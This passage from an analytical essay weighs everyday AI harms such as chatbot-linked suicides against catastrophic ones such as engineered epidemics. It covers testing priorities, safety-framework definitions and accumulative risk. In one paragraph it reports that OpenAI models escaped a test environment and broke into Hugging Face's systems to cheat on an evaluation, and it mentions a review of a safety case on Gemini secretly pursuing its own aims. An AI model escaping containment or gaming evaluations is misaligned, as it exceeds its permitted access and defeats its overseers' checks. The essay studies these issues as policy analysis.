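4. Talk of catastrophe diverts attention from them and serves AI companies.
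5. They can accumulate into a catastrophe.

Gebru and colleagues did not estimate the total harm, and they asked for regulation, not a different division of tests. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do. Testing cannot address part of their complaint, because tests of a finished model cannot show whether its developer mistreated the people who filtered its outputs.

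### Adding up one everyday harm

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of the total harm from everyday and catastrophic causes. The limits philosophers place on adding up small harms hardly matter when the everyday harm is a death, so the claim depends mostly on numbers. A break-even calculation shows what those numbers would have to be for one everyday harm, suicide, to match one catastrophic harm, a deliberate epidemic.

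For the epidemic, we can use the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's model. This figure applies only if AI crosses both capability thresholds without added safeguards.

The most useful data on suicide come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied this share to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. If 1% of them died within a year because of the chatbot, there would be 12,000 deaths.

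However, 1.2 million is a weekly figure and 12,000 is a yearly one. The yearly number of people who show these signs is also 1.2 million if they are the same people every week, and about 62 million if they are different people every week. The true number must be in between, and the 10 million in the table is only a guess. The percentages are the share of these people who would have to die because of the chatbot.

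| Deaths AI adds through epidemics | Of 1.2 million people | Of 10 million | Of 62 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 a year (the six specialists' medians) | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| 12,000 a year (Righetti's medians) | 1% | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 50,000 a year (the rough mean calculated earlier) | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

The highest break-even share is about 1,300 times the lowest, so the table alone can't settle the matter, but suicide statistics narrow the range a little. The World Health Organization estimated that there were 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or about 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 74,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year. The chatbot would have to be responsible for one in six of those deaths to match Righetti's figure of 12,000, which seems high. The specialists' figure of 2,000 would require only one in 37, which is much harder to rule out.

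It is hard to establish that a death happened because of a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody knows whether she would have told one of them if she hadn't had ChatGPT. A full count of these deaths would also subtract the lives that chatbots save.

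The 0.15% figure is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably, and that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Suppose only 0.05% of users really show these signs, and the detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and two-thirds of those would be false alarms.

OpenAI has apparently not updated the estimate. On October 30, 2026, it announced that it would publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), but it has not said which measurements the report will contain (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion users, according to a Chinese news report from August (IT之家, 2026, *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像*). If that many people use it every week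 and the same share of them show signs of suicidal planning, they number 1.5 million, and the break-even share falls from 1% to 0.8%.

So the claim about totals is unproven but not far-fetched. Suicide is only one everyday harm, and deaths from bad medical advice or losses from fraud would add to the total. Safeguards against biological misuse would reduce the number of deaths that everyday harms have to match. If they prevented 90% of the 12,000 deaths, 1,200 suicides a year caused by chatbots would equal the remainder.

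### Who bears the harm

Two categories of harm with the same death toll can affect very different people. Gebru and three colleagues name immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, as calling it a privilege to ignore active harms.

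*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related argument about poorer countries. It accepts that people should not dismiss existential risks (human extinction or permanent collapse), but questions whether they should come first. It points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models, and asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries set the priorities.

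These sources name affected groups but don't measure how much of the total harm each group bears. Their argument also depends on the premise that a harm deserves more weight when it falls on people with little power. Many people would accept that premise, and Voorhoeve's principle includes something like it. But catastrophes also tend to be worst for the poor. An epidemic would probably kill a larger share of the population in countries with few hospital beds and late access to vaccines, so the premise also gives extra weight to many of the deaths in category B.

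Lack of power matters mainly because it makes faults harder to notice. In the earlier comparison with monitoring, testing category A before release saved 42 more lives if the developer would have noticed the fault within a month, and 500 more if nobody would have noticed it all year. Suppose half the victims speak a language that the developer's reviewers can't read, so their cases go unnoticed. The test then saves 21 lives among the users whose complaints get through and 250 among the others, or 271 in total.

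A developer can't rely on complaints from people who don't know that a chatbot misled them, or who have nobody to complain to. This is a strong reason to test everyday behaviour before release in less common languages and with the kinds of users least likely to be heard, but a weaker reason to test more in English, where journalists and lawyers find many of the faults.

### Documented and speculative harms

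In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on public discussion of risk, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The article also quotes a *Washington Post* piece that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". The editorial and the *Post* piece both suggest giving priority to harms for which there is evidence.

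The usual reply, summed up as "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A developer that tested only for harms that had already occurred would not test for category B harms until a million people had died.

The contrast between documented and speculative harms is also less clear when AI's contribution is considered. Everyday harms such as the death that NPR describes are well documented as events, but the chatbot's contribution often is not. Researchers have no event to study for biological weapons, but they have the randomised trials with novices. The evidence about what AI adds is therefore sometimes better for catastrophic harms, although it covers only some of the steps that lead to an epidemic.

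Some risks that looked hypothetical in 2023 have since led to recorded incidents. Domino and Weedon recount that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems to collect data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The incident shows that models can cause damage outside a test in ways their developers did not intend, though nobody died and it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

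Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the catastrophic scenarios for a different reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people remained in control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. If AI is normal in this sense, they argue, its main downsides will probably resemble those of earlier technologies, including problems such as inequality, and drastic measures against uncontrollable AI will make things worse.

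Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. The case for testing category B doesn't depend on the median outcome. In the example, an event with a 0.1% yearly chance is absent from the median future but still causes half of the expected deaths. Such testing also fits well with their advice. They want governments to prepare for catastrophes mainly through resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks, and to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal. Capability evaluations reduce uncertainty and don't by themselves restrict anyone. Their essay is a better argument against a long pause in development than against testing for dangerous capabilities.

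### Whether talk of catastrophe diverts attention

Gebru and colleagues called it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse. The concern is that attention is limited, so warnings about extinction leave less of it for biased hiring software or fake images.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much impact they would have, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

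People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points on the same scale. The second experiment showed one sign of distraction. Readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

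These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about budgets. A participant could rate every risk highly, whereas a developer that assigns a specialist to pathogen testing for a week can't assign the same person to self-harm testing. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that public discussion should not be "either-or". That is reasonable advice for a discussion, but a testing budget involves such choices. The experiments also measured reactions immediately after reading, so they can't show how years of warnings affect legislators or executives.

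Evidence from inside companies is scarce. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. This suggests that the group needs more people, but it doesn't show that work on catastrophic risks took them away. That would depend on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the money it spent on catastrophic risks. It might have hired more reviewers or built a faster model.

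People who suspect that talk of catastrophe serves companies are partly concerned about who gets to manage the risk. Domino and Weedon argue that when people see risk as a property of the model, they leave it to the developer's technical experts and give less attention to questions about rights and accountability. Much of the early coverage of the Hugging Face break-in was about a "rogue" agent. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the same experiment reaching the internet in May. Independent investigators described several human design decisions that contributed to the incident, but treated the company's governance as outside their scope.

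Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, warn of "safety-washing", in which a company talks about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation of its present products. This is a real risk, but fear of catastrophe can also hurt companies. Officials' concern about hacking capabilities led to the June 2026 directive that made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models. Talk of catastrophe also hasn't stopped authorities from investigating everyday harms. The same month, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

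A warning may be true even if a company benefits from it. Possible self-interest is a reason for outsiders to check how a developer chooses its harm categories, and it is equally a reason to check a company's public assurance that its chatbot is safe for teenagers.

### Definitions that leave out frequent harms

The clearest evidence of neglect is in how developers define what their most demanding rules cover. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the 2025 revision and said it would deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

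The change is consistent with the criteria in the revised framework, which require a risk to be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion is usually neither, because it changes people's minds gradually and there is usually time to respond before the damage becomes severe. But the same is true of most harms that build up over many conversations, so the criterion excludes them however large their total is.

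Google DeepMind's definition has a similar effect. In a 2025 paper on the company's approach to safety, Shah and colleagues describe severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and leave it to society to decide which harms qualify. If we apply this definition to one incident at a time, it excludes category A, because none of the category's 10 million incidents significantly harms humanity, although together they kill 1,000 people a year.

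*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes this definition and reports six reviewers' criticisms of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers objected that the argument did not define severe harm or explain why it left out lesser harms. For their own review, they used a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties "arising from a single incident". Their threshold is clearer, but it also excludes category A.

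Whether everyday harms pass a threshold can depend on what counts as one incident. In the earlier example, a faulty update led to 10,000 deaths in a year, but no single conversation led to more than one. The deaths pass every threshold in this section if they are counted as one incident. Counting by cause seems better, because the developer can prevent all of these deaths by correcting one fault. It would also bring some everyday harms under the strictest rules without lowering any threshold.

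Other frameworks do include manipulation. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. But both address manipulation on a large scale, so neither covers a chatbot that talks one lonely person into a bad decision.

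Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which removes the boundary between everyday and catastrophic harms. They compare a research community that ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent with one that considers only projects aimed at future catastrophes. They conclude that the first will do better, because the second will pass over some projects that would have prevented more harm.

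They also consider the worry that their definition would take resources away from catastrophic risks. They reply that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it prevents more harm. They suspect that it often would not come first, but they don't offer an estimate.

Their rule is close to the rule of equal marginal value, and it has the same weakness. It works well if people can estimate how much harm each project would prevent. But if they systematically underrate projects whose benefits are hard to measure, reserving part of the budget for catastrophes may prevent more harm than ranking all projects on one list. The same reasoning would justify reserving part for slow everyday harms, such as emotional dependence.

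Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice is easier to accept. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because they were in its training data. A method that removes one may help to remove the other, so they recommend that companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Some tests will still need separate specialists, since expertise in virology doesn't help someone judge a conversation about suicide.

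### Everyday tests that developers have added

Developers have been adding tests for everyday harms, so "neglected" is less accurate than it was in 2023. Before releasing its models, OpenAI already tested their replies about suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it announced that it would also routinely test for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, for example by writing ideal answers and grading replies.

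The table shows how often GPT-5's replies met OpenAI's standards on three sets of deliberately difficult conversations, before and after an update.

| Subject of the conversations | Share of weekly users showing signs | Acceptable replies before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

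The model initially did best in the area OpenAI had been testing longest. In the two new areas, half or more of its replies fell short before the company began measuring them. This comparison is rough because the test sets may differ in difficulty, but it suggests that models handle a harm less well when it is left out of routine testing. It also suggests that a first round of work on a neglected harm can help a great deal. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies became 65% to 80% less common in real conversations.

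These estimates measure how well replies follow OpenAI's own policies, not how many people suffered less harm. The clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also did not state a minimum score for release. It apparently has no rule that can hold back a model for doing badly on emotional reliance, as it does for a model at the High level for biological weapons.

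Some safeguards also depend on more than the model. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that the system meant to warn parents about a teenager at risk had not done so. Testing only the model's replies would miss this failure, because the model can reply well even if the alert never reaches the parents. Developers therefore need to test the whole service, including the alerts.

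The measures OpenAI announced in October 2026 also concern everyday harms or attacks by individuals. ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and it will be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person. OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. As Rijo points out, it gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. Until the company publishes such details, outsiders cannot judge whether its increased efforts are enough.

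### How small harms could become a catastrophe

The claim that everyday harms can accumulate into a catastrophe challenges the division between everyday and catastrophic harms. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of bad events. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and sets out an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

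Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem seems manageable alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into war.

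As an invented example, suppose a severe shock occurs once every 20 years and kills a million people only if public information, hospitals and payment systems all fail together. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing during a shock, all three fail in one shock out of 1,000, and the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. If everyday harms double each chance to 20%, all three fail in eight shocks out of 1,000, and the expected toll rises eightfold to 400 deaths a year. A developer that counted everyday incidents one by one would miss the additional 350 expected deaths a year.

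Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that became global. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse. The second objection is that nobody can predict how so many disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh sees this as a reason to monitor them, with simulations and early-warning signs, but acknowledges that researchers still have to develop the methods.

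The accumulative hypothesis describes a plausible mechanism, but nobody knows how likely it is. It also applies to some everyday harms much more than others, and Kasirzadeh does not suggest that every social harm could contribute to a collapse. Misinformation, surveillance and mass unemployment can weaken institutions. The deaths in category A are terrible for the families, but if they are scattered across many countries, they probably do little to weaken a hospital or a parliament. A developer that accepts the hypothesis therefore has a reason to test for manipulation but little additional reason to test medical advice.

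Testing one model before release would also reveal little about this kind of harm, because it comes from many companies' systems affecting the same society for years. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Developers could contribute data that only they have, such as how often people use their models to produce political propaganda.

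The scenario supports a focus on everyday harms less clearly than it first appears to, because the final shock is itself a catastrophic cyberattack. In the invented example, halving the frequency of such shocks lowers the expected toll from 400 deaths a year to 200, and so does restoring just one of the three systems to its original reliability. A developer worried about accumulation therefore has reason to test for both hacking and manipulation, and to spend more on whichever would reduce the danger at lower cost.
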